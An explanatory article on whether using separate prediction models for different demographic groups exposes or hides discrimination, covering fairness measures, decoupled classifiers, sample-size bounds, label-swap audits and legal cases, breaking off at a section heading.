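# Separate AI models for different demographic groups: do they expose discrimination or hide it?

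## What does it mean to route people to different models by group?

Group routing means using a person's sex, age band, race or other group to choose which prediction model to apply to them. Employers, lenders, hospitals and prisons use prediction models to estimate things they cannot yet observe, such as whether an applicant will do well in a job or whether a patient will have a heart attack. Many use the same model for everyone, while others keep several and assign each person to one. Researchers disagree about whether group routing makes discrimination easier to find or builds it in.

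Suppose a company hiring for a warehouse uses screening software that scores applicants on how likely they are to do well in their first year, based on their years of experience and a test mark. Recruiters interview anyone who scores 60 or more. In the routed version, the software first looks up the sex the applicant entered on the form, then scores men with one formula and women with another. The developer fitted each formula to the records of past employees of that sex.

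Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. For employment in the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin (U.S. Code, 1995), and a separate act covers age. The rule that reads the form and picks a formula is the router, and each formula it can pick is a submodel. A pooled model would be a single formula that the developer fits to all past employees together and applies to every applicant without the group label. Such a model is group-blind, meaning that it does not receive the protected attribute as an input. It may still receive a proxy, which is another input that carries information about the protected attribute. If women are half of all applicants but 90 of the 100 who list netball as a hobby, netball is a proxy for sex.

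People also belong to several groups at once. An intersectional group consists of people who share two or more attributes, such as Black women or women over 60, and averages can hide how its members fare. Suppose one in ten well-suited female applicants is Black and the rest are white. If the tool wrongly rejects 30% of the Black women and 10% of the white women, the rate for all women is 12%, close to the rate for white women.

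Doctors already route patients by sex when they use the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with one set of equations for women and another for men. The 2025 US blood-pressure guideline uses an estimated risk of 7.5% as a threshold in decisions about medication. A woman with average risk factors passes that threshold at 68 and a man at 63, according to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The choice of which attributes to route on can change. The older equations that PREVENT replaces split patients by race as well as sex, and the association left race out of the new ones partly because it wanted to remove race from clinical algorithms, according to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*. Outside medicine, the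 US federal prison system scores men and women on separate scales for the risk of reoffending, and some lenders keep separate credit scorecards for younger and older applicants.

### Error rates and calibration

To judge whether routing helps or harms a group, we need a way to count mistakes. Suppose 100 women apply to the warehouse, and 40 of them would do well there. The tool passes 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. Its false negative rate, the share of suitable people it turns away, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Its false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people it lets through, is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Its error rate, which counts both kinds of mistake, is 22 out of 100, or 22%.

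A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual success rates, so that about 80 in 100 of the people it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. If 90 in 100 of the women with that estimate succeed, the model is miscalibrated for women and underestimates their chances.

A model can be perfectly calibrated for two groups and still have very different error rates for them. Suppose a hiring tool gives only two estimates, 80% and 20%, both exactly right for each sex, and recruiters interview everyone who gets 80%. Among 100 women, 50 get the higher estimate, and the false negative and false positive rates are both 20%. Among 100 men, 80 get the higher estimate, so the recruiters turn away only 4 of the 68 men who would do well (6%) and interview 16 of the 32 who would not (50%). The error rates differ because the two groups have different mixes of strong and weak candidates, not because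 of a modeling error.

This is why Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, regard equal performance across groups as an unreliable test of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. They also cite an earlier result that fitting a good model to each group yields calibrated scores but generally leaves unequal error rates when the outcome is more common in one group than another. Two auditors may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same routed system if one checks calibration and the other checks error rates.

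### Four ways to use the group

Separate models are one of several ways a system can use group membership. The table compares how an invented applicant, Ana, fares under a pooled model and under four systems that use sex or may come to track it. Ana has 4 years of experience and a test mark of 70. The pass mark is 60 unless the table gives another.

| How the system uses sex | Ana's score | Result |
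|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pooled model: 5 points per year, 0.5 per test mark) | 20 + 35 = 55 | Rejected |
| As one input among others (the model adds 6 points for women) | 55 + 6 = 61 | Interview |
| Through group-specific cutoffs (60 for men, 54 for women) | 55 | Interview |
| Through separate models (women's formula: 2 points per year, 0.8 per test mark) | 8 + 56 = 64 | Interview |
| Through a learned gate (weight 0.4 on the women's formula, 0.6 on the men's) | 0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 52 = 56.8 | Rejected |

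When sex is one input among others, a simple formula adds the same amount to every woman's score. A decision tree of unlimited size is more flexible. It can split on sex first and then grow entirely different branches for women and men, which effectively makes it two models.

Group-specific cutoffs change the pass mark for each group but not the score. Developers can set the cutoffs so that error rates match across groups, a method that *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) describes alongside separate models. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley proved that if an organization must keep two groups' selection rates within a set distance of each other, the most accurate way is to take the best available estimate for each person and apply a different cutoff to each group.

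A separate model for each group changes the ranking inside the group, whereas a flat bonus or a lower cutoff keeps any woman who was ahead of Ana ahead of her. A second applicant, Beth, has 10 years of experience and a test mark of 40. The pooled model scores her at 70 and she gets an interview, but the women's formula scores her at 52 and she is rejected. Routing helps Ana but hurts Beth, a difference that comparing women with men would not show.

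Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) gave this design its usual name, decoupled classifiers, in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. Each group has its own classifier, which is applied only to that group. They argue that one simple model often cannot serve two groups equally well, and they measure the accuracy lost by using a single model as the "cost of coupling". However, a small group may have too few records to support a model of its own. In intermediate designs, a developer can train each group's model on everyone while giving that group's records extra weight, or train several models on everyone and pick whichever performs best for each group.

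A mixture of experts is a neural network in which a learned gate weights or selects several component networks, the experts, for each input, so nobody writes a routing rule. The gate's weights add up to one, and the final score is the weighted sum of the experts' scores. In the table, the gate gave a weight of 0.4 to the formula that happens to suit women. If Ana's résumé had mentioned netball, the gate might have given that formula 0.7, giving her a score of 60.4, enough for an interview.

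Hwang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, trained a network with four experts on labeled photographs of faces. The gate received only features of the image, yet without a correction it relied on different experts for different demographic subgroups. This result, from one image dataset and a small network, shows that a gate can come to track a group but is little evidence of how often that happens. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, built a system that learns its own division of the population and a separate classifier for each part, without any demographic labels. One then has to check whether the parts line up with sex or race.

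### Why deleting the label is not enough

Much of the pressure to leave the group out comes from the law. In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, when step stools might do. Impact claims remain available under Title VII, although the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 opinion that the federal framework for them is unconstitutional (HR Law Watch, *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny*, 2026).

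A group-blind model isn't given an applicant's group, but it can often infer it from the rest of the file. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models asked to guess the applicants' gender and ethnicity scored 0.911 to 0.980 on gender and 0.925 to 0.997 on ethnicity, on a scale of accuracy where 1 is perfect. When 18 models judged the résumés, they favored markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although every variant for a given job had the same qualifications. The researchers chose stereotypical markers, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

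Other résumé studies also found that protected attributes can be inferred when they aren't stated. In 80 test cases in *PopResume* (2026), the résumés omitted the protected attributes, and in 49 of those cases the model inferred the attribute from other fields and used it in the score. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be recovered from German résumés written by language models after the researchers had anonymized the text and neutralized its gendered wording.

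Trying to equalize outcomes with a model that doesn't see group membership can have strange effects. Lipton and his co-authors built an artificial hiring record in which employers had hired on experience alone, men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women generally had longer hair. They applied a method that uses sex during training to bring hiring rates closer together, but produces a classifier that doesn't use sex when making decisions. The classifier nearly equalized the rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, though the old practice would have hired them.

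Even a blind model that nobody has tried to adjust can misjudge whole groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 loans from a US online platform whose model excludes race and gender. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid more than their risk warranted. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, below every other racial group, which suggests that they paid less. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers rebuilt a blind model from the same inputs. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. When they added race and gender, the estimates matched actual defaults in every group, but the lender could not lawfully use such a model. It would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points. (The borrowers' race and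 gender were themselves estimates, from names and places of residence.)

Pfohl and colleagues explain that removing the group label from a model's inputs does not make its predictions worse if people with the same values on the other inputs have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Otherwise, a model that uses the label will predict better than one that does not.

### Two claims about explicit routing

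If group differences remain after the label is removed, there is a case for using the label openly. An explicit router is a written rule, so anyone with access to the system can see that it uses sex and can compare the two formulas. According to a guide for machine-learning researchers from the Stanford AI Lab, developers' first defense against a charge of disparate treatment was that they had not used protected attributes as features. A company with an explicit router cannot use that defense. Dwork and colleagues add that their method forces the designer to write down how much accuracy to trade for how much parity between groups. Lipton and colleagues think policymakers could reason about group cutoffs more easily than about the tuning parameters of a blind method. Hwang similarly argues that an auditor can inspect the weights of a learned gate, while a network without experts has nothing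 comparable to inspect.

The opposing claim is that a system that records its use of an attribute is still using it. A man with the same experience and test mark as Ana would score 52 on the men's formula and get no interview, solely because of his sex. Dwork and colleagues themselves warn that people could use decoupling to discriminate, that some jurisdictions forbid it for tasks such as hiring, and that it is unclear which intersections of groups to consider or how far to subdivide them.

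The other half of the objection is that a system split by sex encourages people to check it only by sex. A model can pass separate tests for race and gender and still discriminate severely against Black women, as the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that the harm to people in several groups can exceed the sum of the harms attached to each. Yet most audits of language models examine one identity at a time, according to *LLM GerryMandering* (2026). *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a related failure in software that predicts which students will succeed. Methods that adjusted for one attribute at a time helped least when a student's gender was recorded as "Unknown". A router with only "male" and "female" categories has no obvious place to send these students.

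None of these studies compares audits of routed systems with audits of pooled ones, though, so they leave open whether routing narrows what auditors check or whether they would have looked at only one attribute anyway. The warehouse company's log would list which of the two formulas scored each applicant. The company could tell whether Black women did worse than white women under the women's formula only if someone had also recorded race.

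## When do separate models predict better for every group?

Developers usually use separate models for different groups to improve accuracy. With unlimited data, separate models never have to do worse than a single model trained on everyone, because a developer could always give each group a copy of that model. With limited data, they can do worse for some groups, and the average accuracy across everyone may not show which ones. Computer scientists have therefore tried to work out which groups benefit from their own model, by how much, and how many records that takes.

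### What one shared model can cost

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) start from an extreme case in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, the published version of their 2017 paper. A single measurement perfectly predicts the outcome in two groups, but majority members succeed when it is positive and minority members succeed when it is negative. The most accurate linear model that doesn't use the group label gets every majority member right and every minority member wrong.

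Giving that model the group label does not fix this, because the label only adds a fixed number of points for one group, like Ana's six points in the warehouse example, while the weight on the measurement stays the same for both. No such model can be right more than half the time in both groups. Two separate models, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, make no mistakes.

The cost of coupling measures how bad this can get for a family of models, such as all linear models. For a given population, take the error of the best single model in the family, which may use the group label, and subtract the error of the best set of separate models from the same family, one per group. The cost of coupling is the largest value this difference reaches over all possible populations:

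cost(C) = max over D of [ lowest loss of one model in C − lowest loss of K models in C, one per group ]

C is the family of models, D is the population and K is the number of groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that with two groups, the cost of coupling is at least 1/4 for linear models and for decision trees of limited size.

For linear classifiers, four kinds of people are enough for the proof. Suppose the warehouse's applicants are split equally among men with a forklift license, men without one, women with one and women without one. The men with a license and the women without one do well, and everyone else fails. On a plot of sex against license, the successes sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the failures. The best line misclassifies one corner, a quarter of the applicants. Separate models for men and women classify everyone correctly.

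The argument for trees is similar. An outcome can depend on several yes-or-no facts, including the group, so that changing any one of them reverses it. A tree for one group has one fewer fact to check, so it needs half as many leaves as a tree for both groups. If the developer limits the shared tree to that smaller size, at least half the people reach a leaf before the tree has checked every fact, and their predictions are no better than a coin toss. The shared tree is therefore wrong for at least a quarter of people.

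These populations are artificial, and the cost of coupling is a worst case. A cost of 25 points means that in at least one possible population, whichever single model the developer picks, some group would have an error rate 25 points lower under another model from the same family. It does not measure how often real groups are like that. The cost also depends on the limits of the family, and it is zero for trees of unlimited size, because one such tree can already act as a separate model for each group.

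### How a designer states the trade-off

Training a separate model for each group still leaves the designer to decide how many people in each group should pass, because each model can be strict or lenient. Dwork and colleagues train several models for each group, each passing a different number of people, and then try every combination of one model per group. They choose the combination with the lowest joint loss, a formula the designer writes that can penalize differences between groups as well as errors.

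Suppose the warehouse company has 100 applicants of each sex and two candidate formulas for each. One women's formula passes 20 women with an error rate of 15%, and the other passes 40 with an error rate of 10%. One men's formula passes 40 men with an error rate of 12%, and the other passes 60 with an error rate of 8%. The joint loss is λ times the average error rate plus (1 − λ) times the gap between the two pass rates, both in percentage points. The most accurate pair passes 40 women and 60 men, with an average error of 9% and a gap of 20 points. The pair that passes 40 of each has an average error of 11% and no gap. When λ is 0.95, the joint loss is 9.55 for the most accurate pair and 10.45 for the equal pair, so the company chooses the most accurate pair. When λ is 0.9, the losses are 10.1 and 9.9, so it chooses the equal pair. Anyone who knows λ can work out how many points of error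 the company will accept to close the gap.

The search is guaranteed to find the best combination on the training data if the joint loss is monotonic, meaning that it never falls when a group's error rate rises and the number of people who pass stays the same. Some reasonable-looking formulas break this rule. One example is a loss that puts a weight of 0.4 on the sum of two groups' error rates and 0.6 on the difference between them. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the loss is 12 + 6 = 18. If the developer worsens the first group's model until both groups have an error rate of 20%, the loss drops to 16. With any weight above one half on the difference, worsening the better group's model can lower the loss. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a curriculum that closes a gap in a class by misteaching the stronger students. A penalty on unequal false negative rates also breaks the rule, so a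 designer who wants to equalize those rates loses the guarantee.

They think a badly chosen joint loss could also let someone use decoupling to discriminate. They raise doubts about how far to subdivide people, and they call it an oversimplification to treat group membership as a clean yes-or-no input, since the information may be obscured and the groups ill-defined.

The method was tested on 47 public datasets, using linear regression. No protected attributes were available, so the first yes-or-no feature with at least 100 records on each side stood in for one. In one dataset the two groups were the most common airline and all the others, and in another they were based on the row of the white king on a chessboard. Compared with a group-blind model, the method reduced error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. The tests show that splitting helps fairly often with ordinary data,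 but results from groups like these are poor evidence about splitting by sex or race.

In a smaller experiment involving pictures of people, researchers trained classifiers to recognize suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits, 44 of women in suits and about 1,300 without suits. They then compared the ten women whom each system ranked as most likely to be wearing a suit. Eight were the same for the shared model and the separate women's model, but one of the shared model's other two was a woman in a tuxedo, which is more typical of the men's pictures. Both systems were 94.5% accurate, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference. The researchers call the example anecdotal.

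### Rationality and envy-freeness

Dwork and colleagues let the designer choose what counts as fair. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, instead set a minimum that any group-specific model should meet. In their motivating example, group A has 604 people and group B has 600, and the features that predict a good outcome in one group predict a bad outcome in the other, with some noise. Because group A has four more people, the pooled model adopts the best rule for group A, which is wrong for 33% of group A and about 67% of group B. Requiring equal accuracy produces a pooled model that is wrong half the time in both groups, while separate models have an error rate of 33% in each.

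Rationality is the condition that each group's submodel is at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model. Envy-freeness is the condition that no group would be predicted more accurately by another group's submodel. If R(g, h) is the error rate of model h on group g, the two conditions are:

- rationality: R(g, own model) ≤ R(g, pooled model), for every group g
- envy-freeness: R(g, own model) ≤ R(g, model of group g′), for every pair of groups g and g′

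Both refer to error on new people, not on the training records. If people want accurate predictions and the conditions hold, most members of a group have no reason to hide or lie about their group. But the guarantee is for the group as a whole, so some members may get worse predictions. The women's formula that kept Beth from getting an interview could still be more accurate for women overall.

The conditions also assume that people want accurate predictions. Patients usually do, but job applicants want to be hired. Ustun and colleagues accept this limit and say that equality between groups is the more suitable standard for hiring and sentencing. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) brought envy-freeness into this field from the economics of fair division. It measured a group's preference by the share of its members who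 receive the desirable outcome, so a group can prefer a less accurate formula. If the women's formula passes 40 of 100 women and the men's formula would pass 50 of the same women, women as a group would prefer the men's formula by this measure, even if it made more mistakes about them.

Zafar and colleagues found that their preference-based conditions allowed more accurate decisions than requiring equal treatment or equal outcomes. In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) object to any fairness condition defined for groups, because it can be plainly unfair to individuals. Their condition requires that no person prefer anyone else's outcome to their own, so Beth would have a complaint that the group version does not cover.

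### Choosing which attributes to split on

A company that records sex, age band and marital status could build a model for every combination, but some combinations would have very few people. Ustun and colleagues therefore search for a partial split. Their procedure starts with the pooled model and tries dividing people by each attribute in turn, training new models for the resulting groups. It keeps the split with the lowest estimated risk of violating either condition, then repeats this within each new group until no split is possible. This produces a series of trees, each assigning people to models. One tree might have a model for young men, one for older men and a single model for all women.

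The procedure then checks each tree on records it set aside. For each of the most specific groups, here the four combinations of sex and age, it compares the model assigned to that group with the pooled model and with each of the other models. Each comparison applies McNemar's test to the people whom exactly one of the two models gets right, to determine whether the split between the models is too lopsided to be chance. The procedure discards any tree that fails a test, then picks the remaining tree that does best on a measure the developer chooses, such as the error rate of the worst-off group.

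Checking the finest groups matters because a split on one attribute can work for men and women overall but fail smaller groups among them. Ustun and colleagues used Zafar's training method on census records split by gender alone, and some groups defined by gender, immigration and marital status would have done better with the other gender's model.

The tests treat a tree as harmless unless the data show otherwise, which favors splitting when a group is small. The tree above has three models for four groups, so it needs 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 comparisons. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, each comparison must reach a significance level of about 0.8%. Suppose older women have 50 records in the set-aside data. Only the pooled model is right on nine of them, and only their assigned model is right on two. Their error rate is then 14 points higher under the assigned model, but a gap at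 least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is above the 0.8% threshold, so the tests don't reject the tree.

### How many people each group needs

Ustun and colleagues also proved how much data is enough. Rationality and envy-freeness hold for every group, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each group has at least this many training records:

n = (64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2|Z|²/δ)) / ε²

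In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, |H| is the number of candidate models, and |Z| is the number of groups. The margin ε is the smallest amount by which the group's own model beats the pooled model and every other group's model on the training data.

With 1,000 candidate models, four groups, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a margin of 10 percentage points, the first term is 64 × 6.908 = 442.1 and the second is 4 × ln(640) = 25.8. Dividing their sum, 467.9, by 0.01 gives about 46,800 people required in each group. A margin of 5 points would raise the requirement to about 187,000. At the 10-point margin, tripling the number of groups to 12 would add fewer than 900 people per group. Splitting further is therefore hard mainly because each group has fewer people, and only slightly because each group needs more.

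The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 46,800 people per group, the guarantee holds for any population, so the formula has to allow for very misleading samples. A group of 2,000 may do well with its own model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments support this, since none of the five datasets had groups close to that size. The researchers trained linear models and counted a violation whenever a test on new records showed that a group would have got better predictions from the pooled model or another group's model. The table compares the tree procedure, which in this version directly minimizes the number of errors, with fitting a separate logistic regression to every finest-level group.

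| Outcome predicted | People | Groups | Violations, one model per group | Violations, tree | Models in the tree | Largest accuracy gain for any group, tree (points) | Change in accuracy gap between groups, tree (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49,440 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10.0 | +1.9 |
| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30.8 | −6.8 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
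| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Rearrest for violence | 10,960 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

The tree had no violations in any dataset, often with fewer models than groups. In two datasets the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew, even though no test detected harm to any group. This is consistent with the researchers' aim of avoiding harm rather than producing equality.

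The tree only partly explains the absence of violations. The same procedure with logistic regression produced five violations across the datasets, as many as training one logistic model per group. Logistic regression minimizes a smooth substitute for the number of errors, so a group's own model may not be the best one for it even on the training records. Minimizing the number of errors directly avoids this problem. The tests could still have missed small losses, because a quarter of the apnea data split among six groups leaves only about 125 people per group to test on.

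### When a group-blind model must lose

Neither the theorem nor the tree explains why splitting helps on some datasets and not others. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) defines the benefit of splitting as the error of the worst-off group under the best group-blind model, minus the error of the worst-off group under the best separate models. Unlike the cost of coupling, this measure describes a particular population rather than the worst possible one, and its baseline is a model that never receives the group label. The paper measures error as the average distance between a model's estimate and the true probability of the outcome.

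The benefit of separate models depends on whether people with the same inputs have different chances in the two groups, and on whether the inputs already reveal the group. Suppose men and women who apply to the warehouse have the same mix of experience and test marks, but at every level 70% of the women and 50% of the men succeed. A group-blind model must give a man and a woman with the same inputs the same estimate. To keep the larger of the two groups' errors as small as possible, it must estimate 60%, which is 10 points wrong for everybody. Separate models are exactly right, so the benefit is 10 points, or half the difference between the groups. Collecting more records or using a more sophisticated group-blind model would not reduce this benefit.

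Separate models have no advantage if people with the same features have the same chances in both groups, because one model is then right for both. The same is true if the groups' features never overlap. If every woman who applies has a test mark above 60 and every man has one below it, the mark is a perfect proxy for sex. A group-blind model can then learn one rule for marks above 60 and another for marks below it, and so treat the two groups just as two separate models would.

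That last case requires a model flexible enough to represent both rules. Wang and colleagues give an example with one measurement, on which one group clusters at low values and the other at high values. Members of the low group succeed when they are above their group's midpoint, and members of the high group succeed when they are below theirs. Any rule with a single cutoff misclassifies about half of one group. A rule with both a lower and an upper limit can pass everyone between the two midpoints, which is almost perfect for both groups. They conjecture that in general, when the groups differ in both inputs and outcomes, more flexible models gain less from splitting. Large neural networks may therefore have less to gain than the linear formulas that most of this theory describes, except where people in different groups have similar inputs.

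Averaging over the whole population can hide the gain from separate models. Wang and colleagues proved that the average gain is at most the smaller group's share of the population times the average difference between that group's chances and the majority's. If the group makes up 5% of applicants and its chances differ from the majority's by 20 points, splitting improves the average by at most one point.

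They tested the theory on 40 public datasets with at least 8,000 records per group, again using an arbitrary feature as the protected attribute. Where the two groups' best models mostly agreed, using separate models helped little. Where the models disagreed and the groups had similar inputs, the theory predicts a large benefit. With logistic regression, two datasets met that description, and both benefited greatly. One of them is the dataset in which Dwork and colleagues had used the airline as the group. Among datasets where both the models and the inputs differed, logistic regression always gained noticeably from separate models, while decision trees sometimes gained little, as the conjecture suggests.

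Separate models have also given mixed results when the groups are defined by real protected attributes. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) tried a separate classifier for each gender to predict people's professions from short online biographies. This barely changed overall accuracy (79.89% to 79.87%) or the typical gap between men and women within a profession (15.65 points to 15.61). Perhaps the wording that identifies a surgeon is much the same for men and women, in which case the theory predicts no gain. A method that equalized true positive rates reduced the gap by 3.67 points but lowered accuracy by about seven points for both genders.

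*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) found the opposite with images of skin lesions. It trained one classifier for each of three skin-tone groups and compared them with a single classifier trained on equal numbers of images from each group. The separate classifiers were better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in all three groups, and they narrowed the differences between groups on every measure. Because the single classifier was trained on balanced data, a shortage of darker-skin images cannot fully explain its weaker results.

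### Why small groups can lose, and what sharing data recovers

When a group has little data, a separate model can predict worse for it than a shared one. Suppose 60% of a small group's applicants do well at the warehouse, against 55% of everyone else, and a company wants to estimate the small group's rate. Using the rate for everyone else gives an error of 5 points. An estimate from the group's own records is right on average, but it will typically miss by about 7 points with 50 records and about 2 with 500. With fewer than roughly 100 records, the rate for everyone else is the better estimate. A model with many inputs has more to estimate, so it usually needs more records before splitting helps.

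Wang and colleagues put a bound on this effect, but it is very loose. Even for a rule as simple as a pass mark on two inputs, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 100 percentage points when the smaller group has 1,000 people, so the bound can't be used to tell whether splitting will help or hurt. With 100,000 people, the allowance falls to about 12 points.

Transfer learning, which uses data from one population to improve a model for another, offers a compromise between separate and shared models. Dwork and colleagues train each group's model on everyone's records, but multiply the weight of other groups' records by a number between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives fully separate models, and a weight of 1 counts all records equally. The best weight depends on how much the performance gaps between candidate models vary by group. If one model beats another by 8 percentage points for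 men and by 3 for women, the gap differs by 5 points. Let Δ be the largest such difference over all pairs of models. According to their analysis, a group's model should be trained only on that group's records once there are at least (2/Δ²) × ln(2|C|/δ) of them, where |C| is the number of candidate models and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, that is about 2,100 people if Δ is 10 points, and about 8,500 if the groups are more alike and Δ is 5 points.

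Nobody knows Δ in practice, so Dwork and colleagues tried eleven weights for each group and kept the one that predicted best on records left out of training. This made a significant difference on some of their 47 datasets. Without it, a single model that used the group label clearly beat separate models on some of them. Borrowing can still leave some groups worse off, and Ustun and colleagues point out that some losses remained in those experiments.

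Another safeguard is to keep the pooled model as a fallback. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, built such a system for medical images, where a standard network was up to 13 points worse at ranking skin lesions for one age group than for another. They note that separate classifiers can do worse than a pooled one when groups are similar, because the pooled model learns their shared patterns from more data. Their system trains one network on everyone to turn each image into a set of features, pushing those features to differ by group, and then fits a classifier for each group on top. It compares each group's classifier with the pooled model on set-aside data and uses whichever does better for that group. In tests on three medical datasets and two face datasets, they report smaller gaps between groups, with no group worse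 off than under the pooled model.

A second version of the fallback chooses the combination of classifiers that narrows the accuracy gap between groups, without letting any group's accuracy fall below the pooled model's. Suppose the pooled model is 90% accurate for younger patients and 80% for older ones, and their own classifiers reach 92% and 81%. Using both raises accuracy for both groups but widens the gap from 10 points to 11. Using only the older patients' classifier narrows it to 9. Unless the developer puts enough weight on overall accuracy, the system keeps younger patients on the pooled model, even though their own classifier is more accurate.

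Research on hate-speech detection also points toward selective use, though it concerns models that receive demographic details as inputs rather than separate models. The details describe the people who labeled the messages, who often disagree about what counts as hateful. *When Does Demographic Information Help* (2026) reports that these details improved predictions more when the same combinations of attributes had appeared in training. The correlation was weak, at 0.156 with a third category for unclear messages and 0.081 without it, so this overlap explains only a little of when the details help.

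Choosing a model for each group still depends on how much data the smallest group has. If a clinic has set aside 20 test images from older Black women, and the group's own classifier gets 15 right while the pooled model gets 14, the system switches the whole group to its own classifier because of one image.

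## Does an explicit router make disparate treatment easier to detect?

An auditor who suspects disparate treatment usually starts with one person and asks whether the system would have treated her differently if she had belonged to another group. When a written rule routes people to models, the auditor can test this by changing one entry on a form. Supporters of explicit routing therefore expect it to make discrimination easier to detect. But somebody has to check, and in two American cases a written rule about race stayed in use for years.

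### Changing only the label

In a label-swap test, the auditor changes only a person's group label and scores them again to see whether the result changes. The warehouse's formula for women gives 2 points per year of experience and 0.8 per test mark. Suppose the men's formula gives 6 points per year and 0.4 per test mark, and both have a pass mark of 60.

| Applicant | Experience and test mark | Women's formula | Men's formula |
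|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 years, 70 | 8 + 56 = 64, interview | 24 + 28 = 52, rejected |
| Beth | 10 years, 40 | 20 + 32 = 52, rejected | 60 + 16 = 76, interview |

Beth fails under the women's formula but would pass under the men's, and the reverse is true for Ana. These swaps prove that the system treats identical qualifications differently depending on sex, and that the difference doesn't always hurt women.

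Swapping the label for every applicant gives an idea of how often this happens. Suppose 500 women apply, of whom 210 pass on the women's formula, 200 would pass on the men's, and 150 would pass on both. Then 60 pass only on the women's formula and 50 only on the men's. The result depends on sex for 110 women, or 22%, although the two pass rates differ by only two percentage points.

One job applicant ran a test like this herself. iTutorGroup, which hires online tutors, rejected her immediately when she applied with her real date of birth. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview, according to the trade news site HR Dive. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, more than 200 people in total. The company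 agreed to pay $365,000 and denied the allegations. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, notes that many commentators called this the agency's first AI hiring case, although the software just asked for a date of birth and applied an age limit. If the allegation is right, a 57-year-old woman could also have passed the age check by changing only her sex.

The test must be repeated more times when a system's output varies from one moment to the next. The Stanford AI Lab guide describes an experiment that Datta and colleagues ran without needing to see Google's code. They opened 1,000 new browsers, randomly set the gender on Google's ad settings page to male or female, and sent all of them to the same job websites. Google then showed an ad about changing careers 1,816 times to the male browsers and 311 times to the female ones.

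Changing an entry on a form doesn't change a person's sex, though, and the guide lists three objections to treating the two as the same. First, some scholars doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to someone had they been of a different sex or race, since nobody could have changed either. Second, sex and race affect much of what happens to people later, and a test that holds everything else fixed leaves those effects out. If women do more of the child care, Beth might have had 12 years of experience as a man, but the swap test still uses 10. Third, estimating the 12 requires strong assumptions about how the data arose.

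A swapped record may also describe no real person. For example, if a clinic's heart-risk formula for women counts pregnancy complications, changing a patient's label to "male" can produce a man with pregnancy complications, whose score on the men's formula has no clear meaning. These objections matter a great deal if someone claims that the 24-point gap is the whole effect of sex on Beth's chances, but an artificial record is good enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the software uses the label.

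### Reading the formulas side by side

An auditor who can see both formulas can work out which applicants to test by subtracting one formula from the other. The women's formula produces the higher score whenever the test mark is more than ten times the years of experience, so routing helps women with high marks and short careers and hurts women with long careers and modest marks.

The auditor can also ask the company why a year of experience counts three times as much for a man. Perhaps managers used to give experienced women the same routine work as beginners, so their experience predicted little. The formula would then be accurate about the past but would still penalize Beth for how those managers assigned work.

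But weights are easy to misread. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that when several inputs carry much the same information, a training algorithm keeps whichever ones predict best, so a model's inputs don't reveal what causes the outcome. The women's formula may give experience a low weight only because women's test marks already contain most of the same information. If the submodels are large neural networks, the auditor has no short list of weights to compare and has to go back to swapping labels.

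### Comparing each submodel with a pooled model

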